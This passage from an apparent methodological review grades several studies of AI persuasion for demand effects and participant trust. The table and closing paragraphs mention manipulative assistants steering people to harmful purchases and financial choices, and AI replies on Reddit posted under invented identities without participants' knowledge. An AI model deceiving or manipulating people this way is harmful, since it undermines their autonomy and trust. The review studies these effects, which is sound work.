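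| Hackenburg and colleagues: donations, AI against canvassers | Low | Low | Real money, and both asked for the same gift |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: petition signatures against placebo | Medium | Medium | The chatbot asked for the signature, and the study then offered the chance to give it |
| Liu and colleagues: quiz answers | Low | Medium | Participants could win money for being right, but couldn't look anything up |
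| Sabour and colleagues: harmful choices | Medium | High | Imaginary purchases with an assistant that seemed meant to help |
| Akbulut and colleagues: financial choices | Medium | High | Participants could expect to lose 50 cents at most |
| The Reddit experiment: deltas won by AI replies | Low | Low | Nobody knew there was a study, though the invented identities added credibility of their own |

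Signing a petition is real behaviour, but the petition result gets a worse grade than the donations because it compares people whom a chatbot asked to sign with people whom nobody asked. Participants may also have felt safer giving their email address to a campaign that researchers had chosen. The GPT-4 debates get a better grade than their measure would normally earn. They rely on a rating given straight after the conversation with nothing at stake, but participants had been told to win, so those who wanted to help the researchers had little reason to agree with their opponent.

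The grades for trust are less certain than those for demand, because no study has varied only who appears to have supplied the chatbot. *The persuasive power of large language models* comes closest in one respect, reporting that a model's apparent country of origin made no difference to how persuasive it was. This suggests people pay little attention to who built a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they are influenced by a university presenting it to them.

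Exposure to demand effects doesn't always weaken a study's argument. Velez and colleagues included an overt conversation mainly to show how much larger effects look when people have to sit through a persuasive chat. If demand inflated the effect of that conversation, their warning about survey experiments becomes stronger.

Costello and colleagues can reply that the promoting chatbot was much less effective when they restricted it to accurate arguments, so participants were responding to its claims as well as to who had supplied it.

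Akbulut and colleagues can reply that an experiment that would earn a better grade would be unethical, because it would have to put people's savings or health at risk. The best defence for Sabour and colleagues is their neutral assistant. Participants who used it chose among the same imaginary products, so a general lack of care about pretend purchases can't explain why those with the manipulative assistants chose so much worse.
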